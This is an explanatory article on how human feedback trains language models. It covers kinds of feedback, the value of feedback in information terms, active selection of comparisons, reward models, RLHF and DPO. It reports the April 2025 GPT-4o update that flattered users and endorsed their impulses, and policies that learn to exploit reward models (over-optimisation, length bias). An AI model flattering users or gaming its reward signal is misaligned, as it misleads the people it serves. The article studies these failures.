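# Human feedback in human-AI collaboration: how it improves machine-learning systems and what it is worth

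## What human feedback is and how it reaches a model

In machine learning, human feedback is any response by a person to a model's output that someone records and uses to change the model's later behaviour. The person may be a rater, whom a company pays to judge or correct outputs, or a user, who is using the system for their own task and whose responses the company may log. Feedback from both raters and users has helped shape how chat assistants such as ChatGPT behave.

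A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights, and training is the process that adjusts those numbers. A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Its first round of training, pretraining, uses a huge body of text, a good deal of it from the internet. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, write the quantity that pretraining tries to raise as

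$$\sum_i \log P(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

where $x_i$ is one token of a text and $x_{<i}$ is everything before it. The sum goes up when the model gives high probability to what people really wrote. Whether the text does what a reader asked for doesn't enter into it. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, blamed this gap for models that make up facts or ignore requests: continuing a web page is one goal, and doing what a user wants is another.

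The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The model can therefore be treated as a policy, a rule that gives each possible output a probability, and feedback is used to move probability from worse outputs to better ones. Developers mostly do this by fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of data.

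### Changing the conversation and changing the weights

Suppose a worker at an online shop asks an assistant to draft an email to a customer whose kettle arrived broken. The first draft says the refund will arrive within three days, but the shop's finance office needs ten working days. She tells the assistant this, and the second draft gives the correct time.

Her sentence is now part of the input, so the model computes different probabilities even though its weights have not changed. If she opens a new conversation tomorrow, the three days may well come back. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to make such a lesson last. A developer can store a note outside the model and put it back into the input when a similar request comes up, or change the weights so that the model needs no note. The second way doesn't require changing the whole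 model. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) froze small language models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights and each night trained only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added on top.

A note can be limited to one user, but a change to shared weights affects everyone who uses that version of the model. A correction that is right for one conversation can therefore be wrong as a default. For example, a correction saying that one shop doesn't refund in three days would be wrong for another shop that does. Somebody has to decide how widely each correction should apply.

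### The loop

The feedback loop begins when the model produces a draft, or several different ones, and a person responds. Raters are asked to respond to outputs the developer picked, while users respond only when they feel like it, which makes their feedback harder to interpret. An unprompted thumbs-down probably means the answer was unusually bad, and silence could mean anything from satisfaction to giving up.

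The next step is to store the request, the output and the feedback together, ideally with the model version, because feedback on an old version describes mistakes that the new one may no longer make. Feedback on outputs from the version being trained is called on-policy data. For InstructGPT, the model family that Ouyang and colleagues trained at OpenAI, the requests came mainly from customers trying out earlier versions in a web interface. OpenAI told these customers in a recurring notice that it could train on their data. The team kept at most 200 requests per customer and filtered personal information out of the training set.

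A stored response is still only a click or a sentence, and training needs something it can compute with. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, write this step as a translation

$$\phi: m \to (\mathcal{T}, r_{fb})$$

in which $m$ is the raw measurement, $\mathcal{T}$ is the piece of behaviour that the response is about, and $r_{fb}$ is a value attached to it. For a rating button the translation is close to trivial. For "thanks, I'll sort it out myself" a second model has to guess both what the person was reacting to and whether the value should be −1, 0 or +1. A wrong guess here turns a failure into something the policy learns to repeat.

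The training update then changes the weights. If the person supplied text, fine-tuning can raise the probability of that text. If the person supplied a judgement, developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They fit a reward model, which predicts how good people would judge an output to be. The policy, which is the model being trained, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely.

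The new version may be worse in ways nobody looked for, so developers test it before release. Ouyang and colleagues tested theirs on requests from customers whose data they had kept out of training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a longer series of checks for ChatGPT: fixed sets of test questions, hands-on trials by staff, safety evaluations, and finally an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares their behaviour with everyone else's. In April 2025 these checks failed to stop a faulty update to GPT-4o. The update had looked good in the behavioural tests, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April because it flattered people and endorsed their doubts and impulses. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up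 and thumbs-down ratings. The A/B test also counted these ratings, which made it less likely to catch faults in that signal.

After release, the new version produces outputs and the loop starts again. How often it repeats varies widely. Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can repeat the cycle indefinitely, but most of their comparisons came from early versions of the policy. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, report that they turn user responses into a new version of their coding model as often as every five hours.

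A lot of human input never enters this loop. People wrote the text that developers use for pretraining, but they weren't responding to the model. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, produces a score without changing the model's weights. A rater who compares two drafts for a benchmark is measuring, and the same judgement becomes feedback once a developer trains on it. Approving a single action is harder to classify. If the assistant asks whether to issue a refund and the worker clicks yes, the refund is issued but the model doesn't change. The click becomes feedback only if the company keeps it and trains on it, and then it matters a good deal whether the worker read the details before clicking.

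### Six responses to one email

The first draft about the kettle was polite, rather long, and wrong about the deadline. The worker could respond to it in at least six ways.

She could ignore the draft and write the email herself. That is a demonstration, and it gives the model one complete example of a good answer. It doesn't show what was wrong with the draft, or that the ten working days in her version are essential and her greeting probably isn't. A demonstration doesn't need a draft. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines it as independent of any particular attempt, and the raters for InstructGPT wrote many of theirs that way. Demonstrating well is also hard. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out that a system that infers its goal from demonstrations struggles to outperform the demonstrator, and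 that people often don't demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

Rating takes much less effort. She gives the draft two stars out of five, which shows that something is wrong but not where, and a colleague might give the same draft three. Comparing drafts avoids this difference in how people use the scale. The assistant shows her two drafts, and she picks the second because it is shorter. Her choice is evidence that the second is better than the first, but not that either is good, since both may wrongly promise three days. It also doesn't show that she chose the second for its length. People can make such choices quickly. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of video clips one to two seconds long, and the contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer.

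Or she could edit the draft, crossing out "three days" and typing "ten working days". Unlike a demonstration, a correction starts from an existing attempt. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* writes it as a change $\Delta\xi$ to an attempt $\xi$ such that $\xi + \Delta\xi$ is better than $\xi$. The edit shows where the mistake is and how to fix it. It doesn't show whether ten days is the rule for every refund or only for this one, or whether she approved of the sentences she left alone or had no time for them.

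A written comment can settle that kind of question. She writes, "We always say ten working days, because finance needs them. A bit warmer for regular customers, please. And can you draft a notice for the returns page?" She has given a reason and a scope, which none of the other forms of feedback reliably does. The difficulty is then in interpreting the comment, because its three sentences call for different treatment. Li and colleagues would treat the first as a requirement that any valid answer must meet, the second as a preference that applies under some conditions, and the third as a new request that has no bearing on the quality of the first draft. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) also cites a finding that raters need about three times as long to write a comment as to make a comparison.

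Last, she may give no deliberate response and just send the draft unchanged, ask again in different words, or close the window. Developers call this implicit feedback, behaviour they read as a judgement although nobody asked for one. It is plentiful but ambiguous. Sending the draft unchanged could mean that it was right or that she missed the error. Even thanks can mislead. Kongsilp ran an assistant with simulated customers who saw the conversation but not the database where the assistant's actions took effect. Of the cases the system accepted as good examples, 80% were failures for which the customer had thanked it. Real customers may behave differently, but they often can't see the database either.

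Feedback helps when the person has information the model lacks, the feedback contains that information, and the training method can use it. Here, the worker knows that the correct deadline is ten working days, and the model has no access to that fact. Her correction and her comment both include it, but her rating doesn't. A thousand low ratings could make the model less likely to promise three days, but it would learn the right deadline only if it happened to write "ten working days" at some point and somebody rewarded that answer. Her comment, although it includes the deadline, is of no use to a developer whose training method accepts only numbers.

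### How the practice developed

Jiang and colleagues trace the field to a 1990s agent that took people's advice, written in a programming language. In the 2000s researchers turned to numerical rewards from a human trainer, including for physical robots. TAMER, a method from 2009, treated the trainer's reward as a sign of how good an action was in the long run; COACH, from 2017, treated it as a sign of how much better the action was than the agent's usual behaviour. Two groups independently proposed learning from preferences in 2011, as Kaufmann and colleagues recount. Christiano and colleagues scaled this up in 2017, fitting a reward model to comparisons of short clips and teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of human time. Their agents received feedback on less than 1% of their interactions. Other researchers then applied the method to language, first for tasks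 such as summarising. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues extended it to general instructions, using 40 contractors who wrote demonstrations and then ranked outputs. Raters preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-weight InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times its size. Recent work draws increasingly on ordinary use. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that trains on real conversations, with no raters and no reward model, by comparing the model's original answer with what it would have written had it already seen the user's next message. Cursor's five-hour cycle, which the teaching site Daily Dose of DS dates to March 2026, also draws on ordinary use.

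### Three things people mean by its value

People who call feedback valuable may mean that it improves the current result or that it improves the model later. When a worker corrects the deadline in an email a model drafted, the customer gets an accurate email whether or not anyone trains on the correction. Training on it could also help the model get the deadline right in next month's draft, before she edits it.

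One human response can improve both the work at hand and the model. At Tencent Cloud, developers edited the code that an assistant suggested because they needed it to work. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained the assistant on the developers' final code, and the share of suggestions that developers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. But a response can easily do only one of these things. If nobody records a worker's edit, it helps one customer but doesn't improve a model. A rater who compares two drafts addressed to an imaginary customer helps no one that day, but the comparison may improve millions of later answers.

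The remaining meaning is a price, which doesn't closely follow either of the others. The shop worker isn't paid for supplying the correction "ten working days", though a rater who typed the same correction would earn a wage for it. Its value to the company that trains the model is different again, and depends on how many later users ask about refunds and would otherwise have received the wrong date.

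## What makes a piece of feedback valuable

Feedback can improve a model only if the person giving it knows something the model doesn't, the feedback conveys that knowledge, and training can use it.

### How each condition fails

Feedback adds little when the model could have found the mistake by itself. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, took a strong model's answers to 500 hard requests in mathematics and code and had Gemini 3 Flash plant errors in them. One kind of error removed the condition from a database command, so that it would delete every account instead of only the inactive ones. When they then asked Gemini 3 Flash to improve the damaged answers, it repaired 86.3% of the errors without any hint, though having planted them may have made them easier to find. A message explaining the fix raised this to 95.6%.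 Most of these messages were accurate and clear, but the model didn't need them. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, repaired fewer than half of the errors without help, and the same messages helped it far more.

Sometimes it is the person who lacks the knowledge, like Kongsilp's simulated customers, who couldn't see the database.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a smaller sample to test the effect of changing the signal while keeping the knowledge the same. They wrote three messages about each error. One gave the fix, one only described the problem, and one said only that the answer was wrong.

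| Message | Gemini 3 Flash repaired | Qwen3-8B repaired |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| The answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Somebody who writes "this is wrong" may know the exact fix, but the model gets only about a third of the possible benefit. A model wrote all these messages, and the two models revised their answers without any change to their weights, so the table measures what the messages contain, not the effect of training on them.

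Depending on how a model is trained, good feedback may not improve the answers it gives without feedback. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-weight model on logic puzzles about working out who was lying. A much larger model critiqued each failed attempt, the small model tried again, and ordinary reinforcement learning rewarded it over both attempts. When tested on first attempts, with no critique available, it solved 35.2% of the puzzles, while a model trained without critiques solved 37.3%. The model trained with critiques had learned to use one when it was available, which doesn't help a user who wants a correct answer on the first attempt.

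Song and colleagues then trained the model to give the answer it had written after reading the critique when shown only the original request. This raised its first-attempt score to 80.2%. Training it to predict the critique worked better here, raising the score to 88.0%. Ordinary training doesn't always fail like this. On another puzzle, its score went from 12.5% without critiques to 95.0% with them.

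Small choices in the training method matter too. Reinforcement learning often scores a group of attempts and subtracts the group's average, so that it strengthens only the attempts that did better than the rest. But a really good critique may make every revised attempt correct, and then every difference is zero and the model learns nothing. For $N$ revised attempts that each succeed with probability $p$, this lack of any difference has probability

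$$p^N + (1-p)^N$$

With eight attempts per group and a 95% success rate, all eight succeed in about 66% of groups, and subtracting the group's average score then leaves no update. Song and colleagues avoided this by subtracting the average score of the first attempts instead, so the updates continue as long as the model still fails without help.

### What one more item adds

Suppose a developer already has a set of feedback $D$ and is considering one more item $z$. The marginal value of the item is the expected gain in performance from adding it, less its cost:

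$$V(z \mid D) = w\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(f_D) - L(f_{D \cup \{z\}})\big] - c(z)$$

Here $f_D$ is the model trained on $D$, $L$ is its error on new cases, $w$ is the value to the developer of reducing that error by one unit, and $c(z)$ is the cost of getting and using the item. The value is an expectation because the developer must pay before knowing what the person will answer.

Feedback has less marginal value when it repeats earlier feedback. The first correction of the refund deadline could fix a mistake that thousands of customers would have seen. If a colleague sends the same correction after the model has learned it, the gain is close to zero but the cost is the same, so the marginal value is negative. A repeat is still worth something if the first correction might have been wrong, or if the repeat shows that the rule covers a case the first one left open.

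Covert, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for the Value of Individual Data Points in Machine Learning*, measured the decline. They trained simple classifiers over and over, with and without a given example, on datasets of different sizes. For film reviews, the datasets ran from 100 to 1,000 examples. An example's average contribution followed

$$\psi_k(z) \approx \frac{a(z)}{k^{\alpha(z)}}$$

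where $k$ is the number of examples already in the dataset, $a(z)$ sets the size of the contribution and $\alpha(z)$ sets how fast it shrinks. The exponent was often between 1 and 1.5. At 1, ten times as much data cuts an example's contribution to a tenth. At 1.5, it cuts it to about a thirtieth. Some examples made the model worse. Because the exponent differs between examples, the ones most worth buying for a small dataset may not be the ones most worth buying for a large one. The classifiers were small, so these exponents may not hold for feedback on language models.

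The value of a correction also depends on whether it arrives before or after other feedback, which makes it harder to divide that value among contributors.

Metz and colleagues suggest judging how informative feedback is by how much it speeds up learning, or by how many situations it covers. Coverage is easy to overestimate, because a person may rate a whole episode while reacting to one striking moment.

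### Counting the information

Information theory sets an upper limit on how much information a response can provide. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. Picking the better of two drafts answers such a question, so an error-free comparison provides at most 1 bit. It provides less if the outcome was predictable. If one draft already had a 90% chance of being chosen, the average is about 0.47 bits.

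Mistakes reduce this further. If a rater is right with probability $p$, and both outcomes were equally likely, a comparison carries

$$I(p) = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. For a rater who is right 75% of the time this is about 0.19, so a developer needs more than five such comparisons to get as much information as one perfect comparison would give.

It is realistic for a rater to be right 75% of the time. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) puts typical agreement between raters at 60% to 75%. Two independent raters with 75% accuracy would agree on 62.5% of pairs, since they agree when both are right or both are wrong. Some disagreements, though, come from differences in taste rather than mistakes.

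A correction can carry far more information than a comparison. Suppose the refund deadline could be any whole number of working days from 1 to 32, all equally likely. Typing the right number carries $\log_2 32 = 5$ bits. It would take at least five perfect comparisons to convey the same information, or at least 27 from raters who are right 75% of the time, and the drafts would have to differ in exactly the right ways. An edit to a whole paragraph can carry much more, but many of its bits may reflect the worker's own taste, such as a favourite greeting, and only information that bears on what the model should do differently has any value.

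More detailed answers don't always help. In simulations, *When Less Is More* (2025) recovered rankings more accurately from plain "A beats B" answers than from graded ones when the grades were noisy. Discarding detail can't add information, so the advantage must come from how the ranking method handled the noisy grades.

A developer can also ask several people about the same pair. If three raters are each right 75% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability

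$$0.75^3 + 3 \times 0.75^2 \times 0.25 \approx 0.84$$

The majority vote provides about 0.37 bits of information, or 0.45 if the developer also records whether the raters were unanimous. Asking each of the three raters about a different, equally uncertain pair would provide 0.57 bits in total. Repeated votes make one label more reliable but provide less information per vote.

The calculation assumes that the raters' errors are independent. Suppose instead that all three misjudge the same quarter of the pairs, perhaps because none of them knows the refund rule and "three days" sounds friendlier. The majority is then right only 75% of the time, the same as each rater alone, and would be no more accurate with a thousand such raters. The raters would also agree on every pair, which could easily be mistaken for a sign of quality.

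AI judges can share errors in this way. Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at errors that Gemini 3 Flash repaired only with feedback. When asked to compare the repaired and unrepaired answers, it preferred the repaired one 54.4% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model from the same family, did so 54.6% of the time. In a further test, Gemini 3 Flash judged repairs by the smaller model. It recognised 87.7% of them where it could have fixed the error unaided, and 72.2% where it had needed feedback. A second judge with the same gaps in its knowledge would add little, and training that relies on such a judge may discard the corrections the model most needed.

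### Choosing what to ask

Even if different questions usually teach a model more than repeated ones, the developer still has to choose which to ask. A hundred answers to one request form 4,950 possible pairs, and *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) points out that many early pairings are unhelpful when the developer knows nothing about the answers beforehand. Active selection means asking people about the cases where their feedback would teach the model most.

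A reward model may predict 50% for a pair of responses because it hasn't learned what people prefer, or because people have no clear preference. The obvious rule, to collect ratings on the pairs with the least certain predictions, selects both kinds. If two refund emails differ only in "Kind regards" and "Best wishes", the prediction will stay near 50% however many ratings are collected. If raters pick the eventual majority favourite 55% of the time, each answer carries only about 0.007 bits of information but costs the developer as much as any other.

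A better rule trains several reward models on the same feedback and looks for pairs on which they disagree. The expected information gain from asking about a pair $x$ is

$$U(x) = H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p_\theta(x)]\big) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p_\theta(x))\big]$$

where $p_\theta(x)$ is the probability that model $\theta$ gives to the first answer winning and $H$ is the uncertainty of a prediction in bits. If every model predicts 50% for the two sign-offs, both terms equal 1 and the gain is zero. If half the models predict 95% and the other half 5%, the average is again 50%, but each model is fairly sure of itself. The gain is then about 0.71 bits, because an answer would show which models are wrong.

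This rule can still waste money when a developer sends questions out in large batches, since the pairs with the highest scores may all concern the same gap. Melo and colleagues found that the rule did no better than random selection on summaries of Reddit posts, and that only about 70% of the requests in a batch were distinct. Their method, BAL-PM, adds a bonus for requests unlike those already chosen. In tests using human judgements that other researchers had recorded, it needed 33% fewer labels than random selection on the Reddit data and 68% fewer on news summaries, which differed from the training data. These figures concern how well a model predicts human preferences, and the team didn't train a policy with that model. They also warn that the bonus could favour nonsensical requests, because those are unlike the others too.

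*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, tested a method that generated sixteen answers to each request and collected a choice between the two for which the predictions of 100 small reward models differed most. For a request to classify the sentiment of a comment, "positive" and "Neutral." made a useful pair, but "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." did not. With fewer than 20,000 choices, the method matched a conventional run that used 200,000. Pair selection explains only part of this tenfold reduction, because the conventional run collected all its choices on answers from the starting model, and a version that kept updating the policy but picked pairs at random also beat the conventional run. The paper's claim of a thousandfold reduction at a million choices is an extrapolation.

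*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent gain over random choice from selecting the requests for which a policy's answers were least predictable. The policies had up to 7 billion weights and learned directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model. Selection also made each round take about 20 times as long. The measure of unpredictability may partly explain the result, since a request for a poem has many good answers and would score highly on it. Selection did help one fragile 2-billion-weight model, which lost much of its general ability in some runs with randomly chosen requests.

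Which comparisons are most useful also seems to depend on whether the developer is training a policy or a reward model. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared ways of choosing pairs from the answers of 30 models. When they fine-tuned a policy directly on the comparisons, choosing the most uncertain pairs raised its average benchmark score by 0.016, against 0.046 for random pairs. Choosing pairs with a large predicted gap in quality raised it by 0.120 or more, and 5,000 to 10,000 such pairs beat 60,000 random ones. For training a reward model, the most uncertain pairs did about as well as random ones. This may explain why choosing pairs by disagreement worked for Asghari and colleagues, who used the feedback to improve a reward model and then trained the policy largely on other pairs, including those the reward model scored furthest apart.

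Melikidze and colleagues tested one rule that needed no judgements. It paired an answer from a large model with one from a small model of the same family and assumed the large model's answer was better. This rule gave the fine-tuned policy its best average score (0.137) but produced a much worse reward model than random selection did. All three of these 2026 studies used feedback from AI judges or simulated raters, so the savings with human raters could be larger or smaller.

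## Comparisons between answers and the reward models trained on them

Standard RLHF starts from comparisons between two answers. Each comparison carries little information, so a developer needs many of them, and also a way to score answers that nobody has compared.

### Collecting the choices

The developer first needs answers to compare. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts. They took summaries from the model being trained, its starting version, other models, and the people who wrote the posts. Raters saw two summaries at a time and picked the better one. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues showed each rater four to nine answers at a time and asked for a ranking.

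A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, but they overlap. If A beats B and B beats C, the ranking already implies that A beats C. The ranking therefore carries at most $\log_2 9! \approx 18.5$ bits, about half of what 36 separate comparisons could carry. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted: it matched its training examples too closely and predicted new choices worse. Putting all the pairs from one request into the same update stopped the overfitting.

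Raters also need to know what "better" means. In an earlier summarisation project, raters had rewarded summaries that the researchers thought were poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and regularly told raters how well they were doing. They defined a good summary as one that conveys the original post faithfully to somebody who can't read it. Ouyang and colleagues worked with their raters in a similar way, and chose them with a screening test that measured, among other things, how often they agreed with the researchers.

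Instructions to raters can also give a model bad habits. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that nobody could accurately predict it. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this came partly from their own instructions to reward humility about uncertain facts. Guidelines must also set priorities for when aims conflict. The InstructGPT raters put helpfulness first when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when they evaluated the finished model, so they judged it by a somewhat different standard from the one used in training.

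Developers check raters' comparisons by having several people judge the same pairs. Stiennon and colleagues' raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another on 72.6% of pairs. A second group, which supplied no training data and took no screening test, agreed on 77.3%, so screening probably doesn't explain the agreement. These checks covered only samples. To save money, a single rater judged most of the InstructGPT comparisons, so nobody knows whether a second rater would have disagreed on those pairs.

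### When ratings and comparisons disagree

A developer could ask people to score answers instead of comparing them, since an answer rated 5 should beat one rated 4. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected scores from 1 to 7 and direct comparisons for the same 500 pairs of answers. The two formats gave the same result for only 40.6% of pairs.

Most of the mismatches involved a tie. In 45% of pairs, one format produced a winner and the other a tie, which is unsurprising when two slightly different answers can both get a 5. The two formats produced opposite winners in 14.2% of pairs, about a third of the pairs for which both produced a winner.

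Some of this is ordinary disagreement between people. When Bansal and colleagues tested a fourth person's comparisons against the majority view of three others, agreement was only 62.7%, even with half credit when one side called a tie. Whether people compare answers or score them separately also seems to matter, because it changes what they pay attention to. In one example, people comparing two answers chose the denser one and found the other dull, but people who scored the answers separately marked the denser one down for not following the instructions.

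This makes it harder to decide which format trains a better model. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores from GPT-3.5 and another on its comparisons. They had a small language model write 64 answers to each request and used each reward model to pick the best. Human judges compared these picks with the answers of a stronger model. The small model's win rate was 33.9% without a reward model, 39.2% with the one trained on scores and 45.1% with the one trained on comparisons. When the judges gave scores instead, the order reversed, with gains of 5 points for the reward model trained on scores and 4.3 for the other. The difference between these gains is small, but a developer who evaluates in only one format could conclude that this format also produces better training data.

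Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people gave them more consistently than scores. In their simulated robot tasks, a model trained to predict comparisons worked much better than one trained to predict scores, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. In Atari games, neither model was consistently better.

### Turning choices into a reward

A reward model gives each answer a single number. The Bradley-Terry model, which comes from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons, links these numbers to the choices people make:

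$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Here $r(x,A)$ is the reward for answer $A$ to request $x$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 between the two answers' rewards predicts an even split. A gap of 1 in $A$'s favor predicts that people will prefer $A$ 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 predicts 95%. Chess ratings work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

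To build a reward model, developers usually take a fine-tuned language model and replace its last layer, which computes token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number. They then adjust its weights to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the answer the rater preferred and $y_l$ is the other one. Suppose the model puts the brief refund email one point ahead of the warm one. If the rater picks the brief email, the loss is 0.31. If she picks the warm one, it is 1.31, and the update changes the gap almost three times as strongly.

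Only the difference between rewards enters the formula, so adding 10 to the reward of every answer changes nothing. A high reward therefore means only that people would probably choose that answer over answers with lower rewards, not that it is good. A single number per answer also can't represent circular preferences, where people choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. The formula predicts that people almost never choose the answer with the lower reward when the gap is large, but real raters sometimes click the wrong button. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that a rater chose at random.

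Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models predict people's choices by dividing their raters into five groups and training on four at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices of raters they had trained on and 69.6% of the choices of the group left out. Raters agree with one another only about 73% of the time, so there wasn't much room to do better.

Stiennon and colleagues looked for weaknesses in their reward models by asking raters to improve summaries with small edits, then testing whether the models scored the edited version higher. The larger model did so 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% rate at which a separate group of people preferred the edits. When the edit made the summary shorter, the model's rate was only 62.6%, against 76.4% for people. It had learned to favour length more than its raters did. Each doubling of the number of comparisons added only about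 1.1 percentage points of accuracy.

### Training the policy

The policy can now train against the reward model with no person involved. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started from. The first term is the average reward. The second is the KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from its starting point, and $\beta$ sets its weight. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer that has become ten times more likely than it was at the start carries a penalty of $0.1 \times \ln 10$, or about 0.23 points of reward.

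According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty stops the policy from settling on a single way of answering and keeps its answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, for which the model's scores are most reliable. If the penalty is too weak, the policy learns to produce answers that score well but that people dislike, a failure known as over-optimisation.

Developers have usually used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for this step, a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. Training InstructGPT with PPO made the model worse at some standard tests, such as answering questions about a passage. Raising $\beta$ didn't fully fix this and reduced the reward considerably. Mixing in some of the original pretraining text worked better, although the model still trailed GPT-3 on some tests, including translation.

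### The founding experiments

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tested whether human comparisons could replace a reward written by a programmer. They chose tasks that already had such a reward, hid it from the agent and used it to measure the agent's performance. On eight simulated robot tasks, training with 700 human comparisons nearly matched training on the hidden reward. On one of them, human feedback worked better than feedback computed from the hidden reward, apparently because the researchers had told people to favour a robot that stood upright.

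Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. In the driving game Enduro, raters rewarded any progress towards passing another car, and the agent outperformed one trained on the real score with the same algorithm. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because the short clips were confusing. Collecting all the comparisons at the start of training sometimes produced a Pong agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so rallies went on endlessly. The clips people judged had not included this behaviour, which is an argument for continuing to collect comparisons of the agent's current behaviour throughout training.

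Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to language in 2020. They collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries and trained policies with 1.3 and 6.7 billion weights. Raters preferred the smaller policy's summaries to the ones people had written for their own posts 61% of the time. They preferred those of a model ten times its size, trained only to imitate human summaries, 43% of the time. Part of the gain came from the policies learning to write longer summaries. Adjusting for length lowered the preference by about 5 percentage points, but raters still preferred the larger policy's summaries about 65% of the time.

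The comparisons took raters thousands of hours, and the team couldn't put the same effort into new, high-quality demonstrations. The experiment therefore shows that training on comparisons worked better than imitating the summaries Reddit users happened to write, but not that it would beat training on careful demonstrations that took as much work to produce.

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues built InstructGPT by fine-tuning GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 requests, fitting a reward model to rankings of answers to 33,000, and running PPO on 31,000 more that needed no human labels. Raters preferred the full-sized model, with 175 billion weights, to the original GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's input included examples of how to follow instructions. They preferred it to the model trained only on demonstrations about 73% of the time. This last figure is a better estimate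 of what the comparisons added, though collecting them also took additional human work.

The 1.3-billion-weight InstructGPT beat the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 when people judged how well the answers served customers' requests, but the smaller model hadn't acquired the larger one's knowledge. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of its own size.

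For the largest model, the extra training used less than 2% as much computation as pretraining, not counting the raters' work. Ouyang and colleagues measured computation in petaflop/s-days, where one unit is a day of computing at $10^{15}$ operations per second. Fine-tuning on demonstrations took 4.9 units and reinforcement learning took 60, while pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640.

### Training on comparisons without a reward model

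PPO is awkward to run, because the policy must keep writing new answers while other models score them. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can train the policy directly on the comparisons. The method, DPO, starts from a known solution to the RLHF objective. For a given reward, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

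In words, take the starting model's probability for each answer, multiply it by a factor that grows with the reward, and divide by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible answer, so nobody can use the formula directly. But it is possible to rearrange it to give the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

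The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same request. $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels. Putting what remains into the reward-model loss gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

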